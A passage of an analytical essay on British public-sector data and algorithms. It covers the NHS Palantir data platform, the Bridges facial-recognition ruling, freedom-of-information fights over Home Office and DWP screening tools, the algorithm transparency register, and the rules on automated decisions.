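Crider gives a practical reason for consultation, which is that NHS data schemes fail without consent. Her argument depends on patients being able to opt out. If they don't trust a scheme, they will withdraw their records, and the NHS may end up with worse data than if it had taken time to win their trust. Her main example is a 2021 plan to pool the family doctors' records of 55 million patients in England. She wrote in openDemocracy that more than a million people opted out in a month. The government put the plan on hold after a coalition led by Foxglove threatened legal action. Fitzgerald writes in *Why we’re suing over the £23m NHS data deal with Palantir* that an earlier scheme, care.data, collapsed in 2016 after about 1.2 million patients had opted out.

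The harm from opt-outs depends on who opts out. A million people is less than 2% of 55 million, and losing a random 2% of records would do little harm to most statistics. But suppose 2% of a district's patients opt out, and all of them belong to a migrant community that makes up a tenth of the population. A fifth of that community would be missing from the data, and an official using the data to plan clinics would give the community too few clinics.

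Crider writes in *Palantir just got booted out of a government social care contract!* (2021) that mass opt-outs make a dataset "less useful, and less commercially valuable". She doesn't give figures on who opted out, so the size of the effect is unknown. The opt-outs are also better evidence of distrust in the plan for family doctors' records than of distrust in Palantir.

### The Federated Data Platform

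In November 2023 NHS England chose a group led by Palantir to build the Federated Data Platform, under a seven-year contract worth up to £330 million. The platform runs on top of hospitals' existing record systems and gives staff a single view of them. Someone scheduling an operation, for instance, can see the patient's needs and the free operating theatres in one place. Each participating hospital trust (the local body that runs one or more hospitals) controls its own version, and NHS England runs a national one. According to Powell's (2026) House of Commons Library briefing, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, trusts remove names and NHS numbers before sharing data nationally.

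Crider opposed the award beforehand, although she agreed that the NHS badly needed to make better use of its data. She expected the NHS to find it too hard to change supplier (lock-in), because Palantir's technology is proprietary and other government agencies had struggled to leave. She also feared a private monopoly over vital infrastructure, and quoted a letter in which Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, wrote of the market that "we see and intend to capture the whole". Her third objection was that the legal basis was unclear. During the pandemic, a notice from the health secretary had required NHS bodies to share confidential patient information for Covid purposes, but those emergency powers had lapsed.

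The NHS did some things better this time. It held an open tender, although a tender does not give patients a say. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think-tank, told MPs that the platform had perhaps involved more public engagement than earlier national programmes, according to the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). The contract also bars Palantir from marketing NHS data or using it to train an AI model, according to NHS England's *Contract explainer*. The NHS owns the material it commissions, and Palantir keeps its rights in Foundry. These terms address the campaigners' objections to the 2020 contracts.

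When the NHS released the contract in December 2023, 417 of its 586 pages were blank, including important sections on data protection, according to Good Law Project's *NHS signed Palantir contract then carried on negotiating*. NHS lawyers said those pages were still under negotiation, a month after the award.

NHS England now publishes impact assessments for the platform, and outsiders have used them. Yan and Sethi (2026) reported in *Why Palantir’s UK Health Data System Matters Beyond Surveillance Fears* that a 2025 assessment showed the platform gives each patient a code and uses it to link that person's records from different care settings. The National Data Guardian, an official watchdog for patient confidentiality, raised concerns about another assessment, which covers the part of the platform where NHS England holds some identifiable data before removing the identifying details. NHS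 England replied in its *Response to the National Data Guardian’s request* that it had always been open about giving authorised supplier staff access.

The assessments had been published, but in mid-2026 the Commons science committee was still asking what access Palantir had to patient data, who had authorised it and on what statutory basis. Crider had raised much the same question before the contract was awarded.

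### Is the platform helping patients?

By June 2026, 69% of trusts had adopted the platform, according to Yan and Sethi. A health minister had told MPs that it could bring up to £2.4 billion in benefits over time. NHS England also points to the "green" rating that the government's project assessors gave the programme in July 2025, which only 14% of major government programmes received. That rating shows that the programme was on track, but not whether patients were better off.

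The evidence on how patients are affected is hard to interpret. Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, told the Health and Social Care Committee that trusts with little existing technology were benefiting, since almost anything is an improvement on spreadsheets. But he warned that waiting lists can shrink without anyone being seen sooner, because staff use the software to remove people who have died or already had treatment. At the same hearing, two MPs cited a figure of 84% for Chelsea and Westminster hospital from the same newspaper article, but one thought it was the fall in the hospital's outpatient waiting list and the other thought it was the hospital's share of the platform's entire benefit.

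Foxglove says that a third of trusts using the platform's tools are doing fewer operations than before. Like the favourable figures, this is a before-and-after comparison, and Scobie told MPs that nobody yet knows what would have happened without the platform. NHS England's *Evaluation* acknowledges that the statistics regulator has asked for further steps to make the claimed benefits reflect the underlying data.

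Greater Manchester has declined to adopt the platform and uses its own. Hennessy said it could match anything Palantir's version did for a regional health board, and that it also included family doctors' records because the region had spent a long time building public trust. Patients can opt out. He was defending his own system, but his account is some of the best support for Crider's argument about consent, because Greater Manchester worked to win people's agreement and got the kind of records that the national scheme of 2021 had failed to get.

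### Palantir stays until 2029

The first term of the contract ends in March 2027, and two parliamentary committees had urged the government to end it then. On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith told MPs that it would run until 2029. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government will start looking for a new supplier in the second half of 2027 and expects the process to take 18 months. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" but did not say whether Palantir could bid again. Palantir called the decision "good news for patients and for the NHS".

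Ministers had reportedly received a review concluding that it was not practical to replace Palantir's software within four months (Colbert and Chowdhury, 2026, *Nine reasons why the NHS should ditch Palantir*). Crider had predicted something like this, writing that "once Palantir's in, it will be hard to get it out". Foxglove, where she is no longer a director, now says the outcome looks "disturbingly like" lock-in (Hegarty, 2026, *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*).

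The review is weaker evidence than it seems because four months is very little time to replace any national computer system. NHS England says it can export its data at any time and that the contract includes terms for moving to another supplier. In 2021, the health department also replaced a smaller Palantir system for social care with its own.

Hennessy compared the platform to a bank vault. He said the NHS could move its safety deposit boxes elsewhere but would leave behind some of the tools it had used to build their contents. He agreed that organisations that started with little technology were most at risk of getting stuck, and he thinks they also benefit most.

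NHS England has commissioned Imperial College London to lead an independent evaluation of the platform. The final report is due in 2029, by which time the government may already have chosen the next supplier.

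## Do lawsuits and disclosure rules work as lasting checks?

The visa, A-level and NHS disputes all ended in concessions, and a concession binds, at most, the public body that made it. When the Court of Appeal decides a case, by contrast, High Court judges must apply its reasoning to any public body in a similar position. The Home Office dropped the visa tool by letter, without a ruling, so another department could have introduced a similar colour-coding system immediately, and anyone challenging it would have had to argue the case from the beginning.

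### What the Bridges ruling requires

Eight days after that letter, on 11 August 2020, the Court of Appeal gave a judgment with wider force. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, had sued South Wales Police over cameras that scanned the faces of passers-by and compared them with a watchlist. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* he won on three points:

- The rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the interference with privacy lacked a proper legal basis.
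- The force had written its data protection impact assessment on the assumption that the scanning did not infringe the right to privacy. It had therefore failed to assess the risks properly or plan how to reduce them.
- The force had breached the public sector equality duty, because it had never checked, itself or through an independent tester, whether the software was unacceptably biased by race or sex.

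The equality ruling is probably the most useful to later claimants. Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased, and the court did not find that it was. The judges understood why the manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but said this did not excuse the police. An officer checked each match before anyone acted on it, but the judges said this did not satisfy the equality duty, because the duty concerns what a public body does to inform itself. They added that people also make mistakes when identifying faces.

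Bridges lost his argument that the scanning was disproportionate, and the judgment did not ban the technology. South Wales Police resumed using it after the National Physical Laboratory tested the software. The lasting result was an obligation to investigate bias, which also applies to other public bodies.

### Why are there so few rulings?

Few cases get as far as Bridges's did. In *Struggling to combat the code*, public law researcher Sinclair (2025) reports that automation is widespread in British government but has faced very few legal challenges in ten years. Sinclair also reports that no claimant has won a British court case using the data protection rights to object to an automated decision or to get "meaningful information about the logic" behind it.

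There may be few rulings because threats to sue are working. The visa and A-level disputes never reached judgment because the government gave way. But Sinclair lists harms that the law failed to prevent. Local residents lost benefits because of algorithmic outputs, and foreign students lost visas because of unreliable voice recognition software. She leaves open whether officials were simply breaking the law or the law is poorly suited to software.

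Regulatory enforcement has not made up for the limits of lawsuits and disclosure rules. The Information Commissioner, who enforces both data protection and freedom of information law, issued no enforcement notices in 2024/25 and only two data protection fines. Germany and Spain each issued more than 200 such fines.

Sales (2025), a Supreme Court judge, is more hopeful about the courts. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, he says that much of judicial review fits automated decisions fairly well. A court can ask whether Parliament gave officials the power to decide by machine, whether the official considered the individual case, and whether the software relied on irrelevant facts. He doubts that present AI is suited to judgments such as whether someone is "of good character".

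He sees more trouble with procedure. A claimant must normally apply promptly, and no later than three months after the grounds for the claim arise. Someone who loses a benefit in January and learns in June that software flagged the claim is too late, unless a judge extends the deadline. Courts in judicial review also rarely order disclosure of documents or hear expert witnesses. They usually deal with one person's case at a time, although one faulty system may have affected thousands of people.

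Sales suggests that courts should extend the deadline more readily and apply the duty of candour before proceedings start. Where there are signs of a systemic fault, he would make the public body explain how its system works. Earlier candour would have helped in the visa dispute, where Foxglove was complaining of missing details months before the concession. But Sales made these proposals in a lecture, and they don't bind any court.

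Challenging a whole system is harder still. In a 2021 judgment that Sales co-wrote, the Supreme Court held that a policy is not unlawful merely because it creates a risk of unfair decisions. The claimant must show that the policy cannot be operated lawfully, or that it will inevitably lead to unlawful treatment in a material and identifiable number of cases. If a tool wrongly flags one applicant in ten, but the policy does not require officials to flag people wrongly, the claimant may have to challenge the errors one by one.

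### Can judges assess complicated systems?

Ministers can fairly object that judges are not trained to redesign a benefits system. In the *Pantellerisco* case, the Court of Appeal considered Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, whose software compares a claimant's monthly earnings with fixed thresholds. The claimant worked 16 hours a week at the minimum wage, which should have exempted her from a cap on benefits. But her employer paid her every four weeks:

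- Four weeks' pay covered 4 × 16 = 64 hours.
- The monthly threshold was equivalent to 16 × 52 ÷ 12, or about 69 hours.

The system therefore treated her as working too little in eleven months of the year. In the remaining month she received two pay packets, so it treated her as working enough. The High Court called this irrational, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in 2021. It cited the "extraordinary complexity" of designing such a scheme, which involved assessments the court was "not equipped to judge".

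A year earlier, in *Johnson*, the same court had ruled against the government over the same benefit. The claimants' monthly paydays fell near the end of each assessment period, so the software sometimes counted two months' wages in one period and none in the next. The judges found it irrational for the government not to fix this. They considered the problem narrow and the remedy manageable, whereas changing the rule in *Pantellerisco* raised wider questions about the benefit's design.

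Bridges suggests that judges can sometimes rule without technical expertise, since they don't need to understand a neural network to find that nobody tested it. Sales has raised the idea of an expert algorithm commission to which courts could refer cases that do depend on the code.

He also makes a better case for automation than Crider usually acknowledges. Quick decisions help the people waiting for them as well as the Treasury. Software can find patterns that people miss and, if well designed, leave a record of how it reached a result. Immigration and welfare officials can't compare each new case with every earlier one, so people in similar circumstances may get different answers, whereas a program can apply the same rule to everyone.

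An algorithm can also apply the same mistake to everybody. The A-level model was consistent, and students objected because it took so little account of their own work. Sales accepts that public bodies may not put consistency above the merits of individual cases. When a court finds a fault in an expensive but generally effective system, though, he would prefer an order that gives the public body time to fix it. That seems sensible, provided somebody also goes back to the people the system has already harmed.

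### The sham-marriage tool

Disclosure rules are supposed to let people discover such faults without suing. Their limits are clearest in the dispute over a tool the Home Office uses to identify sham marriages, which couples enter to get around immigration rules. Registrars refer couples if at least one partner has limited or no immigration status, or cannot prove an exemption. The tool then assesses each couple against eight criteria. Couples who "fail" face an investigation and a longer wait to marry, and if they refuse to cooperate without good reason, they will probably be denied permission.

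In November 2020 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, asked for the tool's equality assessment. The Home Office sent a copy with the criteria blacked out. It relied on section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers information whose release would be likely to harm crime prevention or immigration control. To use this exemption, a public body must also show that the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

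The Home Office later disclosed that two of the criteria were the couple's age difference and the number of journeys they had taken together. The assessment had already revealed that a third was unusual behaviour noticed by the registrar, but the other five stayed secret.

The Home Office argued that criminals would "game" the criteria if they knew them. Two professors, giving evidence for the charity, said the danger depends on the criterion. They argued that people can't always change the relevant facts or may not find it worthwhile, and that the weight given to each factor would remain secret. A couple can't change their ages, for instance, but a gang that arranges marriages can choose two people of the same age. In *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024), the Upper Tribunal thought the professors had paid too little attention to this kind of organised deception. Neither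 professor had been allowed to see the secret criteria, so they could hardly say how easy those would be to exploit.

The charity also pointed out that nobody had shown that releasing the first three criteria had led to gaming. The Upper Tribunal, which was deciding only whether the lower tribunal had made a legal error, replied that the lower tribunal could predict harm without past examples. It dismissed the appeal in February 2024.

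The lower tribunal had accepted that there would be "some indirect discrimination", but doubted that the criteria would help anyone understand it. That doubt is the weakest part of its reasoning. In the First-tier Tribunal's *Public Law Project v The Information Commissioner* (2023), the charity had argued that the model learned from the results of earlier investigations under a system that the Home Office itself thought left room for discrimination. An outsider who knew the criteria could at least ask which of them might reproduce any earlier discrimination.

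The tribunal suggested judicial review as another way to tackle discrimination, and the charity started a challenge to the tool itself in February 2023, according to the Public Law Project's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm*. A claimant in such a case is in the position Sales describes, having to challenge a system while most of its criteria are secret. Sinclair reports that in November 2025 the Home Office was still using a machine learning model to pick out couples.

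### Four years for a fraud assessment

A later case went slightly better for the requester. In April 2022 Jake Hurfurt, a researcher at the campaign group Big Brother Watch, asked the Department for Work and Pensions for impact assessments of its fraud-detection models. The department refused, then released redacted copies the next year. During the 2024 hearing it released more, including risk scores and most of one assessment. A ruling in March 2026, nearly four years after the request, let the department keep the rest secret.

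The First-tier Tribunal's *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026) criticises the department's assessments for confusing risks to the public with risks to its own computer systems. The tribunal also found no suggestion, in the two reports of fraud cases the department produced, that the criminals had used knowledge of how the department processed data. It still thought disclosure dangerous, by analogy with a thief who avoids a street with cameras. That reasoning is plausible for details of security and investigations, but less persuasive for information about a risk of unfairness to claimants, some of which the department disclosed after lawyers had questioned its witnesses.

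The dispute partly supports Crider's view that officials disclose more under legal pressure, but it also shows that this pressure can be slow. Even a requester who proves that a department holds more information can lose on cost. Solicitors Journal's *Lotz v Information Commissioner* reports that this happened in a 2026 case about the order in which people were moved to Universal Credit.

### Britain's algorithm register

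The government now publishes some information without being asked. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, introduced in 2021, is a template for explaining what a tool does, how it works and how it affects decisions. Officials post the completed records online, and this collection is Britain's nearest equivalent to the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers that Crider admired.

The UK government made the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mandatory for its departments on 6 February 2024. The requirement also covers certain other central government bodies. They must publish a record for any tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about people, once it is live or in a public pilot, according to Think Digital Partners' *Government putting AI to work across its departments* (2024). Some tools are exempt, for reasons including national security,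 and officials can leave sensitive details out of a record. For the wider public sector the standard is only a recommendation, according to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*. A council that uses software to predict which families need help can therefore choose not to publish a record of it.

Publication has sped up. The UK government's *Working in the open* counted just over 70 records in May 2025. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The article also says departments had kept a promise to publish records for all the relevant tools they had identified as of March 2025. The promise did not cover the public bodies attached to departments, and it depended on officials identifying their own tools.

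Many entries in the UK government's *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations* describe chatbots, drafting aids and calculators. Others cover tools that matter much more to the people affected, such as one that assesses Universal Credit advances for fraud risk. The Home Office's current system for routing visit visas has had a record since December 2024. This is real progress, because applicants had no such record for the streaming tool, which the Home Office dropped before the standard existed.

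The standard is a government policy, not an Act of Parliament, and it gives people no new right to challenge a decision. It falls well short of the "laws with cops" that Crider prefers.

### When does a human decide?

A UK government press release says the records will show how "trained staff remain behind the ultimate decision-making process". Their involvement is reassuring if they have time to think, but it can also keep a system outside the strongest legal safeguards.

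Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gave people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions had legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. The word "solely" excluded most of the systems Crider complained about, because a person was nominally responsible for the final decision. For example, a visa officer in Croydon had six minutes to decide each application rated green.

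Sinclair writes that once a public body says a person was meaningfully involved, a claimant will find it "virtually impossible" to prove otherwise. The claimant would need to know how long staff spent on each case, what their managers told them and how often they overruled the software, and the public body holds all of that evidence. A claimed human role can also weaken the case for releasing the evidence. In rejecting Hurfurt's appeal, the First-tier Tribunal noted that staff examined the cases the department's models had flagged.

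The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law on 19 June 2025, and its rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. They replaced Article 22 and made two main changes. Organisations can now use software alone to make significant decisions in many more situations, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health and ethnicity. A decision also now counts as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement".

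*Decision making machines* (Lewin and Clapp, 2026), a briefing for public lawyers, lists four safeguards for people affected by such a decision. They must get information about it and be able to make representations, ask for human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards are close to Crider's demand in the A-level dispute for appeals that could change a grade.

The new definition should make it harder to defend a decision that an official merely clicked to "approve", although regulators' guidance had already said that token human involvement did not count under the old law. The new definition does not give claimants the evidence they lacked before. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement, so a future government could narrow the protection without a new Act.

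Sales proposes a stricter test for cases where the law gives an official discretion. The official should be able to show that they exercised real oversight of the decision, had the authority and competence to change it, and considered all the relevant data. If courts adopted this test, the public body would have to produce the evidence that claimants cannot get.

### Why Crider stopped litigating

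By 2025 Crider was calling herself "a recovering litigator". She had stepped down as a Foxglove director the previous September to work on competition policy at the Open Markets Institute and the Future of Tech Institute. On Computer Says Maybe, she explained the change by describing a dispute with Facebook in Kenya. She did not suggest that lawsuits against the British government had failed.

Foxglove had worked with Kenyan lawyers representing content moderators, who review violent and abusive posts. An outsourcing company employed the moderators on paper, but a court in Nairobi ruled that Facebook was their true employer and so responsible for their working conditions. Facebook appealed. Crider said the industry then began pushing for a law that would "try and undo our court wins by statute". She concluded that companies with this much political power could escape a court defeat by getting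 the law changed, and that governments would have to break them up before anyone could hold them to account.

The move also changed her attitude to the state. She said she had been averse to state power for roughly the first dozen years of her career, when she represented prisoners and the families of people killed by drones. Now she wants governments to use more of it against technology monopolies, and in 2025 she hoped for a European order to break up Google's advertising business.
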